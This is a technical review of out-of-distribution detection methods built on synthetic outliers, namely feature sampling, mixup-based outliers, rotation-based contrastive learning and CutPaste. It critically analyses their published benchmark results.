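Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS; Tao et al., 2023) uses nearest-neighbour distances to find real features at the sparse edges of the data, then adds Gaussian noise to them to create new points. It doesn't assume that each class forms a Gaussian cluster, so the clusters can have any shape.

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) argues that VOS and NPOS produce outliers with too little variety. Its method, HamOS, generates outliers in sequences, with each outlier starting from the one before. It first scales every feature vector to length 1, which places them all on a sphere. For each class, it then picks the four closest other classes and, for each of those, starts a sequence at the midpoint between the two class means.

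Each candidate point's "OOD-ness" is the average of its distances to its k-th nearest neighbour in each of the two classes, with k = 200 for the CIFAR datasets. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling algorithm from physics, gives the current point a random push and moves it along the sphere, while the gradient of OOD-ness bends its path. HamOS makes three such moves before deciding whether to accept the new point, and repeats this for five rounds. It rejects points that look much more like ID data than the starting midpoint does.

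The algorithm is designed to sample points in proportion to their OOD-ness, but this target distribution is nearly uniform. Two points on the sphere are at most 2 apart, and in 128 dimensions nearly every point is about 1.4 from any given cluster. Long enough sequences would therefore cover the sphere almost evenly. Li and Zhang don't require that, since they want variety and stop after five rounds.

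However, the moves are large. A standard normal vector in 128 dimensions has a length of about 11, so with the published step size of 0.1, each move turns the point by about 65 degrees. Three moves would take it almost to the opposite side of the sphere, much farther than the gap between neighbouring classes. If the code follows the published formulas, many of the outliers are not close to the training data.

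Li and Zhang fine-tuned the same pretrained networks with each method. The table gives average FPR95 on far-OOD test sets. CIDER, a contrastive method, pulls features of the same class together and pushes class means apart without using outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| CIDER | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
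| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

HamOS has the lowest figure in every column, but much of its lead over VOS on CIFAR-10 is not due to its outliers. HamOS scores test images by nearest-neighbour distance instead of energy. That change alone lowered FPR95 from 41.9% to 22.9% on the original CIFAR-10 network, without fine-tuning. HamOS also trains with CIDER's contrastive loss, so its lead over CIDER is a better guide to what the outliers add. That lead is 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

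NPOS did worse than CIDER on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and its classification accuracy on ImageNet was 69.9%, compared with 76.3% for VOS. VOS's results on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, and on average it did no better than the energy score without fine-tuning.

Li and Zhang also ran near-OOD tests. HamOS beat the other methods with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, but no method was clearly best with CIFAR-100.

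### Averaging the features of known classes

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, make each outlier by taking a weighted average of the feature vectors of two training images from different classes, with a random weight λ. The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears when training continues after a classifier gets every training image right. The features of each class move closer to their mean, and the class means end up equally far from a common centre and equally far from one another.

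This geometry puts the averages closer to the centre than the real features. If each of C class means is at a distance m from the centre, a blend of two of them is at a squared distance of

m² · [1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · (1 + 1/(C − 1))]

For the eleven hound breeds, an equal blend of bloodhound and basset is 0.67m from the centre, where m is the usual ID distance. BootOOD therefore treats a short distance from the centre as a sign of novelty. It trains an extra output head to place the averaged vectors on four shells inside the usual ID distance, and a further penalty keeps them from pointing towards any known class. Wang and colleagues discard the extra head after training and use a standard score such as softmax confidence.

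The published algorithm leaves part of this mechanism unclear. It scales each averaged vector to length 1 before measuring its distance from the centre, so training can't just shorten the vector. It also picks the target shell at random, so the head has nothing to predict. Even so, removing the shell losses lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, more than removing any other component.

On near-OOD tests, BootOOD had an AUROC of 92.4% for CIFAR-10, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and 84.2% for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Among the listed methods that used neither retraining nor real outliers, the best scores were 91.5% for CIFAR-10 and 81.6% for CIFAR-100. With BootOOD, classification accuracy stayed about the same on CIFAR-10 and rose from 77.2% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100.

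These results use a different score for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the score was the length of the feature vector, which gave 92.4%. The same score gave only 43.1% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that known CIFAR-100 images have longer feature vectors than novel ones, with little overlap between the two groups' lengths. When softmax confidence is used for every dataset, the CIFAR-10 result drops to 89.2%, below the 90.7% that nearest-neighbour distance achieved on an ordinary network.

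Wang and colleagues say they chose each score on validation data containing only known classes, but such data can't show how well a score detects novelty. The results from the best score on each dataset therefore probably overestimate how well BootOOD would do on a new dataset.

### Moving along the quiet directions

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS; Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) builds outliers from directions in which the members of a class hardly vary. If all bloodhounds had similar ears but very different coats, a small change in the ears would be more suspicious than a large change in the coat. GCOS uses principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation within each class. It excludes the top directions that together cover 90% of the variance and builds outliers from the rest.

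GCOS starts at the class mean and moves along one of these low-variance directions, or along an average of several. To set how far to move, it computes the Mahalanobis distances from the class mean to a separate calibration set of ID images. A binary search finds the two step lengths at which the new point's distance equals the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration distances. GCOS places the outlier at random between these two limits, a region the paper calls a shell. Training uses a margin loss that separates the energies of real features and outliers, and the energy is also the score used at test time.

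GCOS outliers are very different from VOS outliers. Karzanov and Detyniecki use 128 dimensions, where the two percentiles of a Gaussian are at distances of about 12.5 and 13.0. A GCOS outlier made from one direction is therefore 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in that direction and exactly at the mean in the other 127. A VOS outlier in the same space is about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean in every direction.

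Without the rescaling, a GCOS outlier can be closer to the class mean than most real images. For example, if ten directions account for 90% of the variance and the other 118 share the rest equally, the outlier is a little over a third as far from the mean as a typical image.

The method depends on measuring the smallest variances accurately, which takes a lot of data. One test dataset has 1,394 training photographs of ten dog breeds, or about 139 per breed, and some of these are used for calibration. That leaves very few for estimating variance in 128 directions.

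### How good are the GCOS results?

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four problems:

- In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit has a fixed colour in training. The OOD images show the same digits in different colours.
- In Stanford Dogs, the ID data are ten breeds and the OOD data are five similar ones, such as the Labrador for a network trained on golden retrievers.
- In MVTec, the ID data are photographs of intact industrial products and the OOD data show damaged ones.
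- In the retinopathy test, the ID images show five grades of diabetic eye disease and the OOD images show other eye diseases.

The table gives AUROC in per cent. NCIS generates outlier images with a diffusion model. The last column comes from a separate check in which Karzanov and Detyniecki repeated GCOS training with five random seeds.

| Test | No outliers | VOS | NCIS | GCOS | GCOS, five seeds |
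|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 85.60 | 94.71 | 96.72 | 99.50 | 92.90 |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.35 | 99.25 | 99.35 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
| MVTec | 94.86 | 80.37 | 96.50 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
| Retinopathy | 69.74 | 70.52 | 75.29 | 79.23 | 76.60 |
| Mean | 84.64 | 86.21 | 91.97 | 93.47 | 91.40 |

GCOS has the highest mean in the main results, but its five-seed mean is slightly below the NCIS figure. The drop is largest on Colored MNIST, where the main result is more than two standard deviations above the five-seed average. NCIS has no repeated runs, so the table can't show which method is better.

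Colored MNIST is also unsuitable for testing a detector of new classes, because a 7 in a new colour still belongs to the same class. By Ahmed and Courville's argument, a good detector should accept it. Without Colored MNIST, the means are 90.9% for GCOS over five seeds, 90.4% for NCIS and 83.4% for VOS.

The test sets appear to be much smaller than the paper reports. Its appendix lists 856 OOD photographs for Stanford Dogs and 635 for MVTec. But the FPR95 values for GCOS, VOS, NCIS and the network without outliers are all multiples of 1/20 on Stanford Dogs and 1/65 on MVTec, as if there were only 20 and 65 OOD images. On the other two tests, the values are multiples of 1/200.

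Another result in the appendix suggests that the test set has 20 OOD dogs. One variant of the detector did no better than guessing on the dogs, with an AUROC of 50.00% and an area under the precision-recall curve of 83.33%. When ID images are the positive class, guessing gives an area equal to their share of the test set. The 100 ID dogs would make up 83.33% of the test set if there were 20 OOD dogs.

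The dog test set has only 20 images, so GCOS's FPR95 of 0% and VOS's 5% differ by one image. A detector with a true FPR95 of 14% would make no mistakes on 20 images about one time in twenty. Averaged over five seeds, GCOS's FPR95 on the dogs was 24%.

The paper also compares GCOS with older scores such as softmax confidence, but those figures seem to come from different test sets. The softmax score's FPR95 of 96.96% on the dogs matches 830 of 856 images. The values for GradNorm and ViM instead fit the number of ID images, as if someone had counted false alarms among known dogs. The large gaps between these older methods and GCOS are therefore unreliable.

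Training with VOS outliers lowered AUROC on MVTec from 94.86% to 80.37%, so badly placed outliers can be worse than none. The size of the drop is uncertain because the result comes from one reported run on what seems to be 65 damaged products.

Some comparisons keep the VOS loss and change only the outliers. In these, replacing VOS outliers with GCOS outliers raised AUROC on the retinopathy test from 70.5% to 80.1%, but lowered it on Colored MNIST from 94.7% to 93.2% and on separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 from 87.1% to 83.6%. The full GCOS method, with its own loss, reached 82.5% on the same CIFAR test. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, it reached 72.5%, compared with 76.5% for VOS.

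These CIFAR results matter because the paper presents GCOS as a method for near-OOD detection. In object detection on PASCAL-VOC, GCOS also had a higher FPR95 than VOS on both OOD sets. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with far-OOD test images, GCOS and VOS had almost equal mean AUROCs, 94.3% and 94.1%.

### Does a sampled vector correspond to an image?

Du and colleagues note that they can't show their outliers as pictures, because the outliers exist only in feature space. Many of these vectors may not match any possible picture. In the usual designs of the networks they used, the feature layer comes after a ReLU, so every feature of a real image is zero or positive, but a sample from a Gaussian can contain negative numbers. Even if each of 1,024 independent features had a mean two standard deviations above zero, the chance that a sample contained no negative numbers would be less than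 one in ten billion.

Training on a feature vector that no image could produce can still help if it lowers the network's confidence in a region where real novel images land, but the sampling procedure doesn't ensure this. The network could also learn to recognize synthetic outliers by their negative feature values instead of learning to detect novelty. VOS limits this risk by using only the energy, which depends on a few weighted sums of the features.

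A sampled vector also has a limited effect on training. VOS draws it from stored statistics, so no image passes through the network. The outlier part of the loss can therefore adjust the final layer and φ, but it can't train the earlier layers to extract new features. Those layers change only through the losses on real images. BootOOD is a partial exception because it averages the features of images in the current batch, so its outlier loss can also adjust the earlier layers, but only through photographs of known classes.

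Feature sampling can tighten the boundary around the basset cluster, but this helps detect the beagle only if the network already places it outside that cluster.

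## Mixing training examples to make outliers

Unlike a sampled feature vector, a blend of two photographs passes through the whole network, so training on it can affect every layer.

### The same blend as augmentation and as an outlier

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced blending as a way to train more accurate classifiers, not to detect novelty. They combine two training images and their labels with the same random weight λ:

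x̃ = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

ỹ = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values of the two images, and each y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0s for the others. The result is a convex combination, meaning a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The weight comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while a smaller α makes most blends nearly identical to one of the two images.

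An image that blends 70% bloodhound with 30% basset gets the label "0.7 bloodhound, 0.3 basset". Training on such blends instead of the original images lowered one network's error on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%.

A detector can also train on the same blend as an outlier, with a different target. The uniform-label loss sets the target to 1/11 for each of the eleven breeds, while a detector with an extra class uses the label "unknown". The classifier then learns that the picture shows neither a bloodhound nor a basset, instead of learning to divide its confidence between them as it would with augmentation.

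### How MixOE works

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, mix known images with real outliers. Their method, MixOE, takes a trained classifier and fine-tunes it for ten epochs. Each training step works as follows:

1. It takes 32 ID images and 32 images from an auxiliary outlier collection.
2. It draws λ and mixes ID images with outliers, giving the ID images weight λ. One version blends the pixels and the other pastes a patch of one image into the other.
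3. It sets the target for each mixture to ỹ = λ · y + (1 − λ) · u, where y is the ID image's label and u is the uniform distribution over the known classes.
4. It updates the network on both the original ID images and the mixtures.

The loss is

−log p(y | x) + β · H(ỹ, p(· | x̃))

where H is the cross-entropy, as in outlier exposure, and β was 5 in the MixOE experiments. With K classes, the target probability of the ID image's class is λ + (1 − λ)/K. For a bloodhound mixed with a teapot, the hound classifier's target is 91% bloodhound at λ = 0.9, 55% at λ = 0.5 and 9% at λ = 0. The classifier's confidence should therefore fall steadily as the teapot's share grows. Fixing λ at 0 turns the method back into ordinary outlier exposure.

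At test time, MixOE uses the plain softmax score.

### Unseen birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft

The experiments used four collections of closely related classes. Each classifier learned classes from one collection: 200 of birds, 150 of butterflies, 150 of cars or 90 of aircraft. The classes left out of that collection served as near-OOD data, and images from the other three collections served as far-OOD data. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues chose such specific classes to avoid an ambiguity in coarser benchmarks. Whether a leopard should count as novel to a classifier with a "cat" class is debatable, but a bird species missing from a classifier's list clearly should.

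The auxiliary outliers came from WebVision, a collection of web images found by searching for ImageNet's class names. The researchers first removed 491,000 images related to any of the four subjects.

The table gives FPR95, averaged over three random choices of held-out classes. The first column of results is for the softmax score of a classifier trained without outliers.

| Test | No outliers | Outlier exposure | MixOE, blends | MixOE, patches |
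|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, near | 78.6% | 79.9% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Cars, near | 43.9% | 47.5% | 37.0% | 31.1% |
| Butterflies, near | 67.2% | 69.0% | 61.5% | 59.8% |
| Birds, near | 77.6% | 78.6% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Aircraft, far | 28.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Cars, far | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Butterflies, far | 11.5% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Birds, far | 31.3% | 2.0% | 13.7% | 8.1% |

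Ordinary outlier exposure with real outliers removed most of the far-OOD errors but slightly increased the near-OOD errors on all four datasets. Selecting the hardest of these outliers also made near-OOD detection worse on every dataset, and using the energy margin loss with the same outliers raised near-OOD FPR95 on cars to 53.8%.

MixOE reduced near-OOD errors on every dataset, but the remaining errors are large. It accepted 73% of the images of unseen birds, and its far-OOD errors on birds were at least four times those of outlier exposure. The results vary with the choice of left-out classes. On one of the three aircraft splits, the blending version had a near-OOD FPR95 of 83.5%, higher than the 81.5% of the classifier trained without outliers. Wang and colleagues list MixOE's near-OOD AUROC at only about 80% on ImageNet-200, which has broader classes.

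To explain the improvement, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues projected the network's features onto a plane. The real outliers surrounded the far-OOD images but missed much of the area where the unseen classes fell, while the mixtures covered more of it. This pattern is consistent with the improvement, but projecting 2,048 dimensions onto two can make distant points overlap.

### How much of the gain comes from the outliers?

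The same experiments also applied ordinary mixup and its patch-pasting counterpart to ID images only. Compared with the unmodified classifier, blending ID images lowered near-OOD FPR95 by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and pasting patches lowered it by 4.3. The blending and pasting versions of MixOE lowered it by 5.8 and 8.1 points. Augmentation alone therefore produces about half of MixOE's near-OOD gain.

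Augmentation may also explain part of the other half. MixOE raised classification accuracy by about one point on average, while outlier exposure lowered it slightly. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that mixtures close to the ID data act as extra training images, which would help because some classes have only tens of photographs. A classifier that has learned finer differences between known birds may also be better at detecting unknown ones.

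Real outliers made a clearer difference on the far-OOD tests. Pasting patches between ID images increased far-OOD errors on all four datasets, including by 12.2 points on cars. One reason is that a two-class target always gives at least one class a probability of 50% or more, so the network is never trained to give every class a low probability.

### Mixing two known classes

Other methods mix two known classes and treat the result as an outlier, so they need no separate collection of outliers. BootOOD does this with feature vectors. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. It sorts requests to a chat assistant by intent, such as reporting a lost bank card, and flags those that match no known intent.

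DROID turns each request into a vector of 512 numbers. It blends vectors from two different intents, with a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and trains an extra "unknown" class on the blends. One blend in ten is at least 95% a single known intent but still gets the "unknown" label. MixOE avoids this label noise because its training target changes with the mixing weight.

DROID also uses real questions from a reading-comprehension dataset as outliers. On a set of banking requests, it averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.1% for unknown requests. An earlier method that used the same two kinds of outliers scored 71.7%, so most of DROID's advantage probably comes from other parts of the system. In one setting, replacing a text encoder adapted to assistant requests with a generic version lowered F1 on known intents from 90.8% to 65.6%. Rashwan and colleagues varied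 the number of blends and real questions together, so their results don't show what the blends contribute.

### Where mixtures can't go

Convex combinations of training examples always lie inside the convex hull of the known clusters, as Wang and colleagues state, because the convex hull of a set of points is defined as all their convex combinations. Rashwan and colleagues state that their blends, which are also convex combinations, lie outside this hull. That would be correct only if they meant the separate hull of each cluster, because a blend can fall in the gap between two clusters.

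If two classes have centres at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), a blend of the centres with weight λ between 0 and 1 on the first is at (2 − 4λ, 0), which is always on the line between them. A blend at (6, 0) would need a weight of −1, and a blend at (0, 5) is impossible with any weight because the second coordinate is always zero. A detector trained on these blends would therefore get no synthetic outliers at either point.

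Real classes have some spread, which widens the line into a band. Suppose both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, and the outliers are blends of random pairs with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The ideal binary detector then gives these scores, where a higher value means more likely to be ID:

| Point | Location | log p − log q |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Centre of a known class | 1.2 |
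| (0, 0) | Midway between the classes | −7.2 |
| (6, 0) | Beyond one class | 4.2 |
| (0, 5) | Off to one side | 3.7 |

The detector firmly rejects the midpoint but rates both unreachable points as more normal than the centre of a known class. This is the same failure as in the example on a line, and no training example would train a real network to reject either point.

The problem remains with more classes. The centres of eleven hound breeds lie in a flat region of at most ten dimensions, and blending them in pairs covers only 55 line segments. The blends may help if a beagle's features fall between those of a bloodhound and a basset, but they will rarely come close to the beagle if it differs from all eleven breeds in some other direction.

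*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) acknowledges this limit. The method blends pairs of images from different classes in equal parts. To cover the space outside the known classes, it then adds feature vectors sampled from one broad Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

MixOE can produce points outside the convex hull of the training data because it mixes training examples with outliers from outside the hull. Mixing (2, 0) equally with an outlier at (10, 0) gives (6, 0), and with one at (−2, 10) gives (0, 5). But MixOE can only move examples towards outliers that someone has collected.

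The hull also limits a blend only in the space where the examples are blended. A blend of pixels stays inside the hull of the training images, but its feature vector can land outside the hull of the known features because the network's layers are not linear. In feature space, the limit therefore holds strictly for DROID and for BootOOD's starting vectors, but not for pixel blending.

### Collisions, traces and the need for real outliers

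A blend of examples from two classes can resemble a third class. In *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (2018), Guo, Mao and Zhang showed that an equal blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8. They call this manifold intrusion and prove that no classifier can then match both the blended labels and the real ones. If the blend is used as an outlier, the detector learns to reject genuine 8s. In the example above, a third class centred at (0, 0) would be where the detector is most certain that inputs are novel.

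The neural collapse that BootOOD relies on reduces this risk. When all class means are equally far from one another, none can lie on the line between two others. Guo and colleagues train an extra network to predict and avoid collisions, and *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) limits blending to nearby examples. *MultiOOD* (2024), which detects novelty in video, blends the features of each class only with those of its nearest neighbouring classes. Other classes are less likely to lie in the short gap between neighbours.

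Conflicting targets cause a similar problem. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues added ordinary mixup to outlier exposure, so that blends of two known classes got two-class labels and real outliers got uniform ones. The blends and the outliers overlapped in feature space. Classification accuracy fell by up to 10%, and near-OOD detection could be 20% worse than when training without outliers.

Pixel blends have double edges and unusually low contrast. Averaging two unrelated images of equal contrast reduces contrast to about 71% of the original. A network can use these artifacts as a shortcut, which may be one reason why blended objects lowered AUROC so sharply in Du and colleagues' comparison. MixOE's target depends on how visible the second image is, so a network could partly meet the target by measuring that visibility. This shortcut can't explain all of MixOE's results, because photographs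 of unseen birds and cars contain no such artifacts. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) avoids double edges by mixing two class labels and having a diffusion model generate the corresponding image.

MixOE's other weakness is that it needs real outliers. It used at most 70,000, but they came from a cleaned collection of almost two million images, and the researchers also used held-out outliers to choose settings such as β. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) blends auxiliary outliers with one another to get more variety from a given collection. Its proof that blending helps assumes that some blends amount to new kinds of object, and the method still needs an initial collection of outliers.

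## Training against transformed copies of the data

Rotating an ordinary photograph of a bloodhound by 90 degrees produces one that hardly anyone would take. This requires no second photograph or collection of outliers. Rotation only rearranges pixels, so it avoids the double edges and faded contrast that come from blending two photographs. The best-known method that trains on rotated copies uses contrastive learning, which needs no class labels.

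### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise when two altered pictures come from the same original. SimCLR, a widely used version, makes two "views" of every photograph in a batch by cropping it at random, sometimes flipping it, and changing its colours. The network computes a vector z(v) for each view v, and the similarity of two views is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

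sim(v, w) = z(v) · z(w) / (‖z(v)‖ · ‖z(w)‖)

If v⁺ is the other view of the same photograph, the loss for v is

−log [ exp(sim(v, v⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(v, w)/τ) ]

The sum covers every view w in the batch except v itself, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose τ is 0.5, v has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, and the batch contains two other views with similarities to v of 0.5 and 0.1. The fraction is then 0.61 and the loss 0.50. If training lowers the similarity of 0.5 to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.23. Minimizing the loss therefore pulls the two views of one photograph (a positive pair) together and pushes views of other photographs (negatives) away.

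This encourages the network to learn details that a breed classifier can ignore. To tell one bloodhound from another, it may need the shape of the muzzle or the markings on the coat, and those details could also help it detect a beagle.

However, the loss pushes apart photographs of the same kind. When every training image shows a bloodhound, every negative is a bloodhound too, so the loss spreads out the normal class, although a detector would benefit from a tight cluster. Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues (2025) call this class collision in *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection*. Negatives that are not normal images would help, and transforming the training images is an easy way to get them.

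### How CSI uses rotated copies

Researchers had already found that SimCLR learns worse features for classification when a rotated copy counts as another view of the same image. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, short for contrasting shifted instances, use rotated copies as negatives instead. They call a transformation used in this way a shifting transformation. With their published settings, a training step works as follows:

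1. It takes 128 photographs and turns each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gives 512 images.
2. It makes two random views of each image, or 1,024 views in total.
3. It applies the contrastive loss. A view's only positive is the other view of the same photograph at the same rotation. The remaining 1,022 views are negatives, including six of the same photograph turned other ways.
4. A second output head predicts how far each view has been turned, and its cross-entropy loss is added with a weight of 1.

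Neither loss labels the upright images as normal. All four rotations play the same role in training, and the detector appears only when CSI scores a test image. The basic score is

c(x) = maxₘ sim(x, xₘ) · ‖z(x)‖

where xₘ runs over the training images. It multiplies the similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the feature vector. A high value means that x looks normal, the reverse of the novelty scores used so far. CSI then turns the test image all four ways and adds up two kinds of evidence:

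score(x) = Σ aₛ · c(S(x)) + Σ bₛ · hₛ(S(x))

Here S is one of the four rotations, and c compares S(x) with training images rotated the same way. The term hₛ is the rotation head's logit for the correct rotation, which should be lower when the network has difficulty classifying an unfamiliar object's orientation. The constants aₛ and bₛ put the terms on a common scale.

The length of z(x) is informative even though the training loss uses only directions. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening a vector is an easy way for the network to keep the angle between two views of an image small. On CIFAR-10, length alone gave an AUROC of 92.7%, similarity alone 90.1%, and their product 93.3%. Length is not always a reliable signal, as BootOOD's result on CIFAR-100 showed. Lunardi and colleagues found that scores that use length work best at a temperature of about 0.4, while scores without it work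 best at 0.2.

### New classes that CSI finds and misses

In the usual test, the detector trains on one CIFAR-10 class, which counts as normal, and the other nine count as novel. CSI averaged 94.3% AUROC over the ten choices of normal class, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method, which predicted rotations and shifts without contrastive learning. The average rose from 79.8% to 89.6% on CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad classes, and from 85.7% to 91.6% on 30 ImageNet classes.

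SimCLR without rotated negatives reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10. Adding only the rotated negatives raised this to 91.6%, and adding only the rotation head raised it to 88.6%. Some of the full method's gain comes from scoring, since the fully trained network reached only 91.3% with the basic score on a single copy of each test image. The published results average over many random crops as well as the four rotations, and using 40 altered copies instead of 4 added about two points.

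The averages hide some weak pairs. The table shows four of them, with the AUROC when the two classes swap roles.

| Normal class | Novel class | AUROC | Roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 67.0% | 90.3% |
| Deer | Horse | 69.0% | 94.2% |
| Truck | Car | 72.3% | 95.0% |
| Plane | Car | 74.1% | 99.3% |

The density ratio from the binary loss suggests why similar animals are hard. If p₀ is the density of upright training images and p₉₀, p₁₈₀ and p₂₇₀ are the densities of the turned ones, the best possible rotation head gives "upright" a probability of

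p₀(x) / (p₀(x) + p₉₀(x) + p₁₈₀(x) + p₂₇₀(x))

An upright beagle resembles an upright bloodhound far more than a bloodhound lying on its side, so this ratio gives no reason to reject the beagle. The head helps only if it predicts "upright" from features that beagles lack. A network trained on cats can apparently also find the top of a dog. This account doesn't explain why the results change so much when the classes swap roles, or why a network trained on planes accepts cars.

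CSI also has a version for labelled data, which treats each combination of class and rotation as a separate group (so eleven breeds make 44 groups) and pulls together all the views within a group. On CIFAR-10 this raised classification accuracy from 93.0% to 94.8%, and AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 85.8% to 90.5%. Supervised contrastive learning without rotated groups reached an AUROC of 88.6%, so it accounted for more than half of the AUROC gain.

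Far-OOD results for such methods need to be interpreted carefully. Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left noise in two popular test sets. A crude score they built, which only measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, separated one of these sets from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 95.7%. After they corrected the resizing, the crude score's AUROC fell to 44.1%, and that of CSI trained without labels fell from 97.5% to 90.3%. The crude score also reached 85.9% on images of house numbers, which had no resizing error, but only 52.1% on CIFAR-100.

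### Choosing a shifting transformation

Tack and colleagues propose a test for choosing a transformation without novel examples. They train plain SimCLR on the normal data, transform some normal images, and measure the AUROC for separating the transformed images from untransformed ones. They call this AUROC the transformation's OOD-ness and choose a transformation with a high value.

The table compares OOD-ness with detection results on one-class CIFAR-10. The last two columns show AUROC when the transformed images are used as extra positive views and when they are used as negatives. Plain SimCLR scored 87.9%.

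| Transformation | OOD-ness | As positive | As negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffling the image's parts | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Blanking out a rectangle | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

The test identifies the two best transformations but ranks the others inaccurately. Blanking out a rectangle ranks third for OOD-ness but helped less than blur or noise. Combining rotation with shuffling, blur or noise raised AUROC by less than half a point.

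OOD-ness also measures only novelty, while Tack and colleagues want outliers that look novel but still have meaningful content. Pure static would probably score close to 100% despite being a poor training outlier, so someone still has to propose sensible candidates.

### Objects with no right way up

A carpet photographed from above looks equally normal after a quarter turn. The four densities in the formula above are then equal, so a rotation head can do no better than give each rotation a probability of 25%. The contrastive loss does harm here because it pushes normal carpets away from other normal carpets. Tack and colleagues saw this effect on photographs of textures, where CSI did worse than plain SimCLR when it used rotation and better when it used added noise.

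Lunardi and colleagues found signs of the same problem with aeroplanes, which cameras catch at many angles. Their method, FIRM (focused in-distribution representation modelling), changes which views count as positives:

- For a view of a normal image, every other normal view in the batch is a positive, so the normal class contracts into a tight cluster.
- For a view of a synthetic outlier, only the other view of that same outlier is a positive, so different outliers stay apart.

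They compared this with SimCLR's loss and with SupCon, a supervised contrastive loss that pulls all normal images together and all outliers together. They trained with each loss twice, once using rotated copies as outliers and once using real photographs from the web. The table gives AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10.

| Loss | Outliers | All classes | Plane | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Rotated | 92.2% | 90.8% | 81.7% |
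| SupCon | Rotated | 86.5% | 85.0% | 62.0% |
| FIRM | Rotated | 93.4% | 89.7% | 83.9% |
| SimCLR | Web | 91.7% | 91.6% | 78.9% |
| SupCon | Web | 95.5% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| FIRM | Web | 97.4% | 97.6% | 92.1% |

With rotated copies as outliers, FIRM improved the overall result but did slightly worse than SimCLR on planes. Lunardi and colleagues explain that a rotated plane is still a normal plane, so the loss pulls normal planes together while pushing away rotated ones that belong with them. With web photographs as outliers, FIRM's tight cluster improved the result on planes by six points.

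Switching from rotated copies to real photographs raised the result for planes from 89.7% to 97.6%. Part of that gain may be because rotation suits planes poorly, as they have no usual way up. But cats, which do have one, gained slightly more, 8.2 points, so real photographs must also help for reasons unrelated to orientation, such as greater variety.

Keeping the outliers apart from one another matters most when they are rotated copies. SupCon averaged 86.5% with all the rotated images in one group and 92.5% with a separate group for each rotation. Sideways and upside-down cats have little in common except that they are not upright, so pulling them together discards much of what the network could learn from them.

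Tack and colleagues found that adding real outliers to CSI made detection worse. They attributed this to the contrastive loss, which trains the model partly to tell the outliers apart. In the web results, however, FIRM gained four points from real outliers even though it also tells them apart. The more likely cause is therefore that SimCLR pushes normal images away from one another.

FIRM reached 95.4% on CIFAR-10 with rotated outliers when it scored several rotated and cropped copies of each test image, as CSI does. CSI reached 94.3%.

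### CutPaste and local defects

A factory inspecting screws has no use for a detector of new object classes. A scratched screw is still a screw, and almost all of its photograph looks normal. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, design outliers for this case by spoiling a small part of a normal image:

1. Cut a small rectangle, with random size and proportions, out of a normal training photograph.
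2. Optionally rotate it or alter its colours slightly.
3. Paste it back at a random place in the photograph.

A network then learns to separate untouched photographs from pasted ones, using the binary loss.

A variant called CutPaste-Scar pastes a long, thin strip that looks more like a scratch. The three-way version trains the network to classify each image as unaltered, CutPaste or CutPaste-Scar.

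After training, Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of the normal images and score a test image by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, rather than by the classifier's output. A real crack can therefore count as a defect without looking like a pasted rectangle, as long as it produces unusual features. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the real defects hardly overlapped with the pasted images, but both lay apart from the normal ones.

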